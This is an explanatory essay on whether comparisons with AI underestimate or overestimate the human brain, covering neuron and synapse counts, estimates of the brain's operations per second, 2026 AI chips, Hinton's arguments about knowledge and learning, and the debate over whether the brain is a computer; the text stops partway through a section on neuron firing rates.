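# Is the human brain underestimated or overestimated in comparisons with artificial intelligence?

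## Neurons, operations and the units of comparison

Comparisons between the human brain and artificial intelligence (AI) are as old as the artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most AI systems today. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could carry out simple calculations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), they were trying to explain the nervous system and laid a foundation for AI by accident. Engineers, neuroscientists and journalists have since compared AI with the brain by number of parts, speed, power consumption, memory and skill. They disagree about whether these comparisons underestimate or overestimate the brain.

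People disagree partly because the question has several meanings. It can be about capacity, which is how much processing a brain does, usually measured in operations per second. It can be about efficiency, which is how much a brain does with each watt of power and learns from each example. Or it can be about ability, which is what tasks a brain can do and how well. The same person can underestimate the brain on one of these and overestimate it on another.

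In *Hostages*, an essay on the future of mathematics, Mordecki (2026) estimates that the brain draws roughly 20 watts and that a person meets perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood. The largest artificial networks train on about 10¹³ words or word fragments, at least ten thousand times as many, in runs that draw megawatts for months. Someone who compares a fluent person with a fluent program, without considering how each was trained, misses this gap in efficiency and underestimates the brain.

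The same person may make the opposite error about capacity. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second are enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. A single AI chip on sale in 2026 has a higher peak rate, though at lower numerical precision. If Carlsmith is right, people who believe that no machine comes near the brain's processing power overestimate the brain. But he finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible on the evidence from the brain's mechanisms, and reports no consensus among neuroscientists.

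Neither quantity is enough to establish ability. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, nobody could tell from the result how much processing Kasparov's brain did. A fast enough computer still needs the right software to perform a task, which is why Carlsmith makes his estimate conditional on having that software.

### The path of a spike

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive most incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away.

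Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms such as sodium and potassium) different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane of about −70 millivolts in a typical resting cell. Signals that arrive at the dendrites raise or lower this voltage slightly. These changes spread towards the cell body and combine there, though not always by simple addition, since the dendrites do some computation of their own. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond in a pulse called a spike, or action potential. A stronger input may produce more spikes, but it does not make each spike taller.

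The spike travels down the axon to its branching ends, where it opens another set of channels that let calcium in. The calcium can cause small sacs to merge with the membrane and release neurotransmitters, molecules that drift across a thin gap and bind to receptors on the next cell. This junction between the cells is called a synapse. The binding opens ion channels that raise the second cell's voltage if the synapse is excitatory and lower it if the synapse is inhibitory, and the process starts again in that cell. A spike that reaches a synapse does not always release neurotransmitters.

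Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of the voltage shift in one number, the synaptic weight. This weight changes with the past activity of the two cells, over periods from very short to very long. This description follows Carlsmith, who also lists signalling mechanisms it leaves out: chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and alter whole groups of neurons, direct electrical junctions between cells, the effects of electric fields on neighbouring cells, and a possible role for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. It is still unclear how many of these matter for the brain's performance.

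### How many neurons and synapses

The standard figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study by Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group. The researchers used the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample of them. Before that, textbooks gave a figure of 100 billion, with no clear study behind it.

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that the newer figure rests on the brains of four men, with a mean of 86.1 billion neurons and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The 95 per cent margin of error for a sample that small is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the population average could lie between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he found, by Roberto Lent's group on five elderly women, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion by the same calculation. Lent rejected Goriely's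 conclusion in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), which defended the method and stressed how hard post-mortem work on human brains is. Goriely's statistical argument is stronger, but the dispute matters little for comparisons with AI, because the disputed range spans less than a factor of two and most other quantities in this subject are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

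Only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19 per cent, are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The cortex is the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning. Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head.

Synapses are harder to count. Mordecki's figure of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ is the usual one, and recent anatomical data offer a way to check it. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues mapped one cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy. They cut it into more than 5,000 slices, photographed each with an electron microscope, and trained software to find the synapses. The software found about 150 million. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google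 yields maps of human brain* gives the number of neurons in the sample as about 16,000, which works out to about 9,400 synapses per neuron. Multiplying that by 16 billion cortical neurons gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the cortex.

One cubic millimetre from one patient is limited evidence for the total number of synapses, and other work assumes much higher densities. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, more than four times the count in the surgical sample. With the same number of neurons per cubic millimetre, that density would give a total of 6.6 × 10¹⁴. Synapse counts also vary between cells. A single pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses, according to *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary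 Approaches*. The range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ therefore seems reasonable, but any single number within it depends more on choice than on measurement.

### Artificial neurons and FLOPs

An artificial neuron is a short formula. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

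A common choice of f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and the bias is −0.1. The total is 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. If the second weight changes to −2, the total falls to −0.5 and the output is zero. During training, an algorithm makes many small changes of this kind to reduce the whole network's errors on its examples. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. According to Mordecki, the largest current networks have 10¹¹ to 10¹² of them.

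The neuron in the example performs three multiplications and three additions. Each is a floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A neuron with n inputs requires about 2n FLOPs each time it runs.

FLOP/s and FLOP are often confused. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a machine works, while FLOP measures an amount of work, such as the total that goes into training a network. The image classifier ResNet-152, an old example that Carlsmith cites, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a computer would classify a picture in a ten-thousandth of a second but need more than a day for the training. A claim that a machine "matches the brain" in FLOP/s is about running a finished system and leaves out the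 computation needed to produce one.

A figure in FLOP/s also does not imply that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a builder who wants to know whether she has enough bricks to bridge a river. She can study an existing bridge, even a steel one, and estimate how many bricks would do the same job. This would give her a sufficient number of bricks, but not the smallest number that could work, and it would make little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". Estimates for the brain likewise give a sufficient number, and much of the apparent conflict between published figures comes from treating it as an equivalent one.

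The unit also leaves out memory and data movement, which often limit a computer's performance. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory that its synaptic weights required, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

### Hardware in 2026

Nvidia's Rubin is a current AI accelerator, a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that shipments had begun. Each chip has a peak rate of 35 petaflops (3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) in training and 50 petaflops (5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) in inference (running a trained model), according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). Both rates are for numbers in the NVFP4 format, which gives each number four bits, enough for sixteen patterns, plus a scaling factor shared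 by a small group of numbers.

The precision of the operations matters as much as their rate. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move, yet headline figures count a four-bit operation the same as a 64-bit one. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. Eight Rubin chips match that figure on paper using four-bit operations, but Fugaku used 64-bit numbers for scientific work that four-bit arithmetic could not do.

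Nvidia sells a 40-rack system, the Vera Rubin POD, rated at 60 exaflops, or 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This matches the combined four-bit inference rate of 1,200 Rubin chips at 50 petaflops each. AI companies build much larger sites. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips, for example, would have a calculated peak of 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for training in four-bit arithmetic. Actual training runs fall short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

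### Parameters and synapses

Writers often compare a network's parameters with the brain's synapses, since both are adjustable connection strengths. By Mordecki's figures, the brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many synapses as the largest AI models have parameters.

The neuroscientist and computer scientist O'Reilly, in Discover Magazine's *AI and the Human Brain*, holds that the units in these models do something like what neurons do, and that this is more than a metaphor. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain*, the only similarity is that both kinds of network learn by adjusting connection strengths. Even if O'Reilly is right, it could still be wrong to count one parameter as equal to one synapse. That assumes the two do about the same amount of work, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

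Two neurons sometimes connect through many synapses. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that each neuron receives thousands of weak connections and occasionally a powerful one, in which a single axon makes up to 50 synapses on the same cell. An artificial network would usually represent such a connection with one parameter. Counting synapses therefore overstates the number of separate connections in the brain, though perhaps not by much, because these cases are rare.

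Reuse makes a larger difference, and it also means that simply counting synapses and parameters favours the brain. A synapse serves only one pair of cells and on average passes at most a few spikes a second. Many artificial networks apply the same parameter repeatedly to different parts of the input. ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters and uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to process a picture, so each parameter is used something like a hundred times per picture.

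In other respects, a synapse does more than a parameter. A trained model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, whereas synapses keep changing, and new ones grow while old ones disappear. One number may not be enough to describe a synapse's state. A synapse also stores its weight where it transmits the signal, as *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* notes, while a chip has to fetch parameters from memory before it can use them. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and can move 22 terabytes a second, so reading all of it once takes about 13 milliseconds, more than twelve times as long as a spike lasts.

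Biological neurons also differ from artificial ones. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained artificial networks to reproduce the input-output behavior of a single simulated cortical neuron. Most of the networks that succeeded needed about 1,000 artificial neurons.

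## Three views of the comparison

Some scientists think that comparisons with AI underestimate the brain. They include Idan Segev and Mickey London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who worked on the experiment in which about 1,000 artificial neurons imitated one cortical cell. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, thinks people overestimate the brain in at least one respect, because a language model holds more knowledge in far fewer connections. Other writers reject the question because they think the brain is not a computer and so has no processing power to estimate.

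### Why the brain may come out too low

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers set out a detailed case for the brain in a 2015 blog post. He was answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that computers would match the brain's processing power by about 2020 and that human-level AI would follow by about 2030. Dettmers thought that Kurzweil's estimate of the brain was out of date and far too low. His own was about 10²¹ operations per second, a million times the number that Carlsmith considers probably enough. He concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of machine intelligence, was unlikely in this century. The argument has four premises:

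1. A real neuron does the work of a small network, so a method that counts it as one simple unit leaves out most of what it does.
2. Any estimate covers only the mechanisms that neuroscientists already understand well enough to model, and they keep finding more.
3. Evolution has spent hundreds of millions of years improving the brain, so engineers should not expect the same results from much less computation.
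4. People exercise the brain's most impressive skills without effort, and therefore forget to count them.

For the premise about neurons, Dettmers compared the neuron with a convolutional network, a type of artificial network used mainly for images. Such a network slides small grids of weights across a picture to look for the same pattern in every position. He matched each of its main steps to something in the neuron. In his comparison, the synapses act like a layer in which every input has its own weight. Dendrites can produce small spikes of their own, which boost the signals in neighbouring branches. He likened these spikes to max-pooling, a step that keeps the largest value in each patch of the picture and drops the rest. A neuron that reaches its threshold sometimes fails to fire, which he likened to dropout, a training technique that switches off artificial neurons at random so that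 the network does not come to depend on any one of them. If he is right, one neuron resembles a network with two convolutional layers.

This resemblance proves less than it seems to, because a program that imitates a neuron has to reproduce everything the cell does, including anything that doesn't affect what the person sees or decides. Imitating a neuron may therefore take more computation than replacing it with something that does its job.

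The popular version of the argument goes further. In ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine*, a columnist cites the Hebrew University finding that one neuron matches a network of five to eight layers, and concludes that the complexity of the whole brain "explodes exponentially". But the finding multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor, even if a large one. If every neuron is equivalent to 1,000 artificial ones, the brain is equivalent to 86 trillion artificial neurons rather than 86 billion, and engineers could in principle match that with a thousand times more hardware. The columnist also mentions that human neurons have about a tenth as many ion channels as those of other animals, which may help explain why the brain needs so little energy but is no reason to raise an estimate of its processing.

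The second premise, about undiscovered mechanisms, has more force. Dettmers listed about a dozen processes that his calculation ignored, among them:

- signals that run backwards from the cell body into the dendrites
- processing at the endings of the axon
- the shape of the dendritic tree
- direct electrical junctions between cells
- the proteins and genes that a neuron activates in response to its inputs
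- glia

He left some of them out because they were too complicated, and others because there was too little evidence to describe them in equations. He also left out learning, since nobody knows what determines which synapses change. For these reasons he called his figure a lower bound.

Dettmers's estimate is a lower bound only if the brain needs everything he included, at the level of detail he chose. Discoveries about neurons can also lower an estimate, for example by showing that one simple rule captures the effect of many molecular events. Dettmers expected estimates to keep rising because, he claimed, knowledge of neuroscience doubles about once a year. At that rate, knowledge would grow 1,024-fold in ten years, so Kurzweil would have been working in 2005 with about 0.1 per cent of the knowledge available in 2015. Dettmers gave no source for the doubling rate, and learning more about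 a cell does not necessarily mean finding that it computes more. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, found reasons for both higher and lower estimates and thought the reasons for lower ones were stronger. He also admitted that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than their colleagues.

In his argument from evolution, Dettmers said that an animal's brain has almost exactly as many neurons as the animal can feed, and that humans could feed more only after they learned to cook. Natural selection should act most strongly on an organ that needs so much energy. He also pointed out that distantly related species share specialised brain circuits, which suggests that those circuits are hard to improve. He thought it naive for people who do not understand how the brain learns to expect their own algorithms to do better.

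Dettmers considered a kind of objection that he associated with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. The objection is that a bird's flight is extremely complicated and every detail of it matters, yet an aeroplane flies better using only the flow of air around a wing. Dettmers conceded that AI need not copy every detail of the brain, and asked which details matter. That is the right question, but neither he nor his opponents had the evidence to answer it. He also complained that nobody can disprove the claim that better algorithms exist, since only success would settle it. His own position has the same weakness, because a defender of the brain can answer any low estimate by saying that neuroscientists have not found all the mechanisms yet.

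His example of an effortless skill is a traveller who gets off a train, sees someone waving 300 metres away and wonders whether it is the friend who promised to be there. This is a different task from labelling a photograph "person". Comparisons based on chess, exams or arithmetic leave such skills out, which is a good reason to think that people underestimate what the brain can do, though it is not evidence of how many operations the brain uses.

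### Why the brain may come out too high

A neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond, long enough for a two-gigahertz processor to complete two million cycles. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the peak firing rate of neurons at about 200 times a second, seven orders of magnitude below a processor's clock speed. Neurons are also unreliable, since many spikes reach a synapse without releasing any neurotransmitter. If the brain needs many cells to do reliably what a few reliable parts could do, then counting its neurons and synapses overstates its useful processing.

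Both sides accept that neurons are slow and noisy, but they disagree about how much of the brain's machinery exists to make up for it. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses working in parallel, so it can do a great deal even with slow parts. The noise may not be a defect. Dettmers compared a neuron's occasional failure to fire with dropout, which engineers add to their networks on purpose.

They also draw opposite conclusions from evolution, and here the case for overestimation is stronger. A brain has to grow from a single cell, fit through the birth canal and run on food, and brains had to keep each generation alive while natural selection altered them. Designers of a data centre face none of these constraints. Dettmers himself wrote that evolution had optimised brains for the best information processing possible on a species' typical intake of calories. That is a reason to expect the brain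 to get a lot out of each calorie, but not to think that a machine with thousands of times as much power must do as many operations, or the same ones.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel's research on brain size removed another reason for regarding the human brain as exceptional. Scientists had long noted that it is about seven times as heavy as expected for a mammal of human body weight. In *The human brain in numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel argued that this anomaly disappears when one counts neurons and compares humans with other primates. Rodent species with more neurons also have larger ones, so a tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy. From these rules, she predicted that a brain weighing 1.5 kilograms, about the weight of a human one, would have about 12 billion neurons if it were a rodent's and about 93 billion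 if it were a primate's. The human brain has 86 billion, close to the number expected for an ordinary primate brain scaled up to its size.

The study was about animals, so it bears on AI only indirectly. If humans became more intelligent than monkeys mainly by having more of the same parts, there is less reason to believe in a special human ingredient that machines lack. But a neuron count cannot show whether human cells or their wiring differ from those of other primates in ways that matter. The count alone can also mislead. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) that an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, and that about 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum. Dettmers attributed almost all of the human brain's computation to the cerebellum, so by his method an elephant's brain might well have more computing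 power than a person's.

#### Hinton's argument from connections

Digital Scholarship quotes an early version of Hinton's argument about knowledge, which he gave to the television journalist Scott Pelley. He said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than any person. He took this to suggest that the chatbot has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

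Backpropagation is the algorithm that trains most artificial networks. Suppose a network is given a picture of a bird and assigns too little weight to the answer "bird". One could adjust the connections slightly, one at a time, and check whether each change improved the answer, but with a billion connections this would take far too long. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers. It calculates for every connection at once whether a small increase or decrease would improve the answer, then changes them all.

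Hinton has another explanation for the machines' advantage, which he was already giving in interviews in 2023. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his January lecture in Hobart, reports him saying that GPT-5 has about 1 per cent as many connections as a brain but holds thousands of times more knowledge, because copies of a model can pool what they learn. An AI company can train 10,000 identical copies on different parts of the internet, then average the changes to their connections so that each copy gains what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which carry roughly 100 bits each, while two copies of a model can share a billion bits. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes another interview, in which he put the figure at about a trillion bits for models with a trillion connections. The method depends on digital hardware,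 on which identical copies behave identically.

By February his conclusion about learning itself was more cautious. In a StarTalk interview, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, the hosts asked him whether AI systems are better at learning than people. He answered that the two are solving slightly different problems. A person has about 100 trillion connections and lives for two or three billion seconds. With the lower figure for a lifetime, this gives

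10¹⁴ connections ÷ (2 × 10⁹ seconds) = 50,000 connections per second of life.

A large language model has about a trillion connections and, by Mordecki's figure, trains on about 10¹³ words or word fragments:

10¹² connections ÷ 10¹³ words = 0.1 connections per word.

A second of seeing and hearing contains much more than a word does, but the contrast between the brain and the model is still enormous. The model has to fit a huge amount of experience into few connections, and Hinton thinks backpropagation is extremely good at this. The brain has more than enough connections and has to learn as much as it can from each experience. In an interview with AIhub, he made the same point using glances, saying that someone whose eyes come to rest ten billion times in a lifetime has at least 10,000 synapses for each glance.

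Hinton's later version of the argument is more convincing than the one he gave Pelley, and less unfavorable to the brain. If brains and models face different problems, a model's ability to store many facts does not show that it learns better in general. Hinton also acknowledges that nobody knows how the brain gets the information it needs to adjust its connections, so any ranking of the two methods compares a known algorithm with an unknown one.

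The quantities are also a problem. Knowledge has no unit that would let anyone check "thousands of times more". A language model can answer questions about more subjects than any person, but a person's synapses also store how to walk, recognise a voice and find the way home. Parameters and synapses are not equivalent, and the figure of 1 per cent is Hinton's own estimate, because OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-5 when it released the model. His argument does succeed against the common belief that the brain's 100 trillion connections prove it must know more than any machine, since the number of connections is a poor measure of knowledge.

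Hinton also thinks people were slow to recognise what AI systems could do. Infobae's *Geoffrey Hinton advierte sobre el futuro* (2026) reports a debate in Tenerife at which he criticised language experts, including Noam Chomsky, for not revising their opinions when the evidence changed. The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed that scientists had underestimated language models, but said their usefulness would depend on whether their answers were correct and could be checked. Hinton then suggested that AI may come to understand things that people never will, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. This analogy is not evidence, but it is a fair reminder that the human brain need not be the upper limit of intelligence.

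### Whether there is a common measure

Both of these arguments assume that a brain and a computer do the same kind of thing, and that one can do more of it. The psychologist Robert Epstein disputed this assumption in *The empty brain* (2016). He argued that people in every period have described the mind in terms of their most impressive technology, first hydraulics, later clockwork and then the telegraph. He thought the computer was the latest of these metaphors and would be abandoned like the others.

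Epstein's main evidence was a classroom demonstration. He asked a student to draw a one-dollar bill from memory, then again with a real one in front of her. The first drawing was crude and the second detailed, although she had seen dollar bills thousands of times. He reasoned that if her brain had stored an image of the bill, she could have retrieved and copied it. He concluded that experience changes the brain without storing information in it.

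Epstein's demonstration is good evidence that human memory does not work like a file on a laptop's disk. But artificial networks do not keep such files either, so the demonstration does little to distinguish the brain from a language model. In the StarTalk interview, Hinton said that chatbots store no strings of words or particular events, and construct an answer from their connection strengths when someone asks. He described human memory in the same way. His example was John Dean, who testified under oath about White House meetings during the Watergate scandal without knowing that tapes of them existed. Dean was trying to tell the truth, and he conveyed the substance of the cover-up, but he attributed statements to the wrong people and placed people in meetings they had not attended.

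The neuroscientist Romain Brette presented a more careful argument in *Brains as Computers* (2022). He defines a computer as a machine that someone can program, so anyone who says that the brain is literally a computer has to explain what its program is and who wrote it. Brette considers it a figure of speech to say that evolution programs the brain, or that the brain programs itself when it learns. He explains that the metaphor is tempting because words such as "memory" and "calculation" described human mental life before engineers applied them to machines. When neuroscientists then apply these words to the brain, they seem to explain the mind in mechanical terms but are only describing it again in mental ones.

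One can argue that the comparison is meaningless. Operations per second measure how fast a machine runs a program. If the brain does not run a program, it has no such rate to overestimate or underestimate.

The first step is sound, but the conclusion does not apply to the more careful estimates. Carlsmith, as his bridge analogy shows, asks only how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and that question has an answer whether or not the brain is a computer. He does assume that a powerful enough computer could in principle perform any cognitive task that a brain can. Rejecting his question requires denying that assumption, and neither Epstein's argument nor Brette's gives much reason to do so.

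In *The brain is not a computer*, the philosopher Dorothea Olkowski argues that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex, too slow-acting and too bound up with the rest of the body to reduce to the yes-or-no logic of computers. Her evidence comes mainly from research on emotion. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that basic feelings such as fear, rage, care and grief arise in the brainstem, the oldest part of the brain, and that only thoughts about thoughts require the neocortex, the most recently evolved part. Mark Solms, who built on Panksepp's work, maintains that animals and people can be conscious without a cortex. In his account, feelings that arise inside the body allow an animal to navigate unfamiliar situations.

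If Panksepp and Solms are right, an AI system that imitates only language and reasoning leaves out the source of consciousness. Most comparisons between brains and AI, however, are about performance. A machine that felt nothing might still translate a letter or diagnose an illness, so evidence about where feelings arise does not show that such comparisons lack a common measure. That evidence would matter more if some tasks were impossible without feelings. Solms's account of how animals cope with new situations suggests that some might be, but it does not rule out other methods.

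Hinton rejects Olkowski's position entirely. In a television interview with Margaret Hoover, which 观察者网 published in Chinese translation as *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he agreed that sufficiently advanced computing could replace everything involved in being a living human with a body. He thinks consciousness is a property of certain highly complex computations. As support, he pointed out that AI researchers who avoid the philosophical question still write that a system "became aware" that someone was testing it. This shows only how researchers talk, since people also say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. Neither Hinton nor Olkowski has an experiment that would settle the matter.

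#### A neuroscientist's tools and a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard techniques of brain research on a device that engineers already understand completely. They simulated all of the roughly 3,500 transistors in the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation gave them a complete wiring diagram and a perfect recording of every part at every moment, which no neuroscientist has for a human brain.

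The researchers began with the equivalent of brain lesions, disabling each transistor in turn and checking which games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. A researcher who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that one region was specialized for Donkey Kong. But no transistor in the chip is specific to a game. Each performs a small logical step that all sorts of programs can use, even if only one of the tested games happened to need it.

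Jonas and Kording then tried methods that record activity. Neuroscientists often look for cells that respond to a particular feature of what an animal sees, so Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the most recent point on the screen. Many transistors showed a clear relationship, although none has the function of representing brightness. When they averaged the activity over areas of the chip, they found rhythms that looked like those in brain recordings. A statistical search for patterns across the whole chip found a few real features, including the clock signal that synchronises its parts. None of the methods revealed how the chip is organised into registers that hold numbers and circuits that do arithmetic on them.

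The chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain. Most of its transistors have a distinct job, so losing one can stop the whole chip, whereas a brain loses single neurons without noticeable harm. The study's methods may work better on a system with more redundancy. Even so, the study gives reason for caution about estimating the brain's processing from its parts. A researcher who did not know how the chip worked could record its transistors' voltages in great detail without being able to tell that almost all of that detail is irrelevant to the game. Dettmers's list of neural mechanisms raises the same difficulty, because a mechanism's presence in the cell does not show that the brain's performance depends on it.

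The result does not support people who deny that the brain is a computer, though they sometimes cite it. The 6502 is a computer, and these methods failed to find its program. If neuroscientists use the same methods on a brain and find no program, that is not evidence that the brain lacks one.

#### Two meanings of "computer"

In *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (2022), Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on the connections between neuroscience and AI, tried to end the argument about the metaphor by pointing out that the two sides use "computer" to mean different things. In computer science, a computer is any physical machinery that could compute every computable function, given unlimited time and memory. A function is computable if its values can be worked out by following a finite set of exact steps. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow such steps,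 so a brain is literally a computer in this sense.

Outside computer science, people usually use "computer" to mean a human-made device that processes inputs in sequence to produce outputs. Brains are not computers in that sense, or even closely similar to them. Richards and Lillicrap recommend that researchers state which definition they are using. Those who use the technical definition from computer science can then ask what kind of computer the brain is, and those who use the everyday one can describe how the brain differs from a laptop.

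They are right about much of the debate. Epstein has in mind the everyday computer, with its stored files. Brette defines a computer as a machine that someone can program, which is narrower than the definition in computer science, and a supporter of the technical definition can accept most of what he says about metaphors. But agreeing on the word would not settle everything. The technical definition applies equally to a brain, a laptop and the 6502, and it doesn't specify how much any of them can do in a second. Olkowski's claim would also still stand, because she thinks the brain's chemistry does something that binary logic cannot reproduce, whatever the brain is called.

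### The questions on which the views part

With the argument about words set aside, what remains is a set of disagreements about facts:

- How many operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does? Dettmers and Carlsmith differ by a factor of about a million.
- How much of the activity inside a neuron makes a difference to what a person can do? Dettmers's case depends on the answer being "most of it".
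- Can a digital machine reproduce the effects of the brain's continuously varying voltages and chemical signals? Olkowski thinks not.
- How close does the brain come to the physical limits on energy use? If evolution has left little room for improvement, a machine will struggle to do the same work with less power.
- How much does a synapse store compared with a parameter, and how quickly does the brain take information in? Hinton's argument needs figures for both.
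- What can people do that AI systems cannot, and how much experience does each need to learn it?

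## Estimates of the brain's operations per second

Most published estimates of the brain's processing fall between 10¹² and 10²¹ operations per second. Carlsmith sorts them by method. A mechanistic estimate adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells and the signals between them. A functional estimate takes the computation used by a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. A limit estimate uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper bound, and a communication estimate is based on how much information the brain's parts exchange. Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight, and much of the disagreement among other writers is over a few numbers used in that method.

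### Spikes arriving at synapses

The mechanistic estimate simplifies the neuron by leaving out any chemistry that a model doesn't need to reproduce the signals the neuron sends to other cells. It can do this because what happens inside a neuron can affect what a person does only through those signals. Carlsmith therefore estimates the computation needed for ordinary signalling by spikes, for learning, and for any other signals that pass between cells.

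He begins with the number of spikes that reach a synapse somewhere in the brain each second:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second

Then he assigns a cost to each arrival:

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low estimate of one FLOP per spike assumes that an arriving spike only shifts the receiving cell's voltage by the synaptic weight, which takes one addition. An artificial neuron needs two FLOPs per input because its inputs can take many values, so it has to multiply each one by a weight before adding. A spike is either present or absent, so no multiplication is needed. Even if an artificial neuron's input stands for a firing rate, a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so there would still be fewer than two FLOPs per spike. Carlsmith guesses that eight-bit numbers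 would be precise enough for these additions.

The high cost of 100 FLOPs allows for what the single addition leaves out. At a real synapse the ion channels take time to open and close, so the voltage in the receiving cell rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, in an estimate from 2010, charged 40 FLOPs per spike for this time course, at least one for applying the weight and at least ten for learning, which he rounded to 50. With 240 trillion synapses and an average of five spikes per second, the result is

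2.4 × 10¹⁴ × 5 × 50 = 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Sarpeshkar offered this figure as a lower bound, yet it lies within the range that Carlsmith considers sufficient. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations, about twice as many as Sarpeshkar counts, which leaves room for complications. For example, synapses often fail to release any neurotransmitter. Carlsmith expects that imitating these failures would take little computation, since a program can draw a random number, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in a more elaborate way.

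### How often neurons fire

The firing rate affects the estimate as much as the number of synapses does, and people have often assumed a rate that is far too high. Recordings from living animals usually give between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Cells of one type in slices of human cortex sustained an average of more than 300, but that was their maximum rate under stimulation.

The best evidence for a low average firing rate is the brain's limited energy supply. Each spike lets sodium into the cell and potassium out, and pumps in the membrane use energy to move them back. One can therefore estimate how many spikes the tissue can sustain from the energy it consumes and the energy each spike requires. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie did this for the human cortex and estimated that the average neuron fires 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds. When he chose values that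 all tended to lower the energy required per spike, the estimate rose only to 0.94. By his calculation, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

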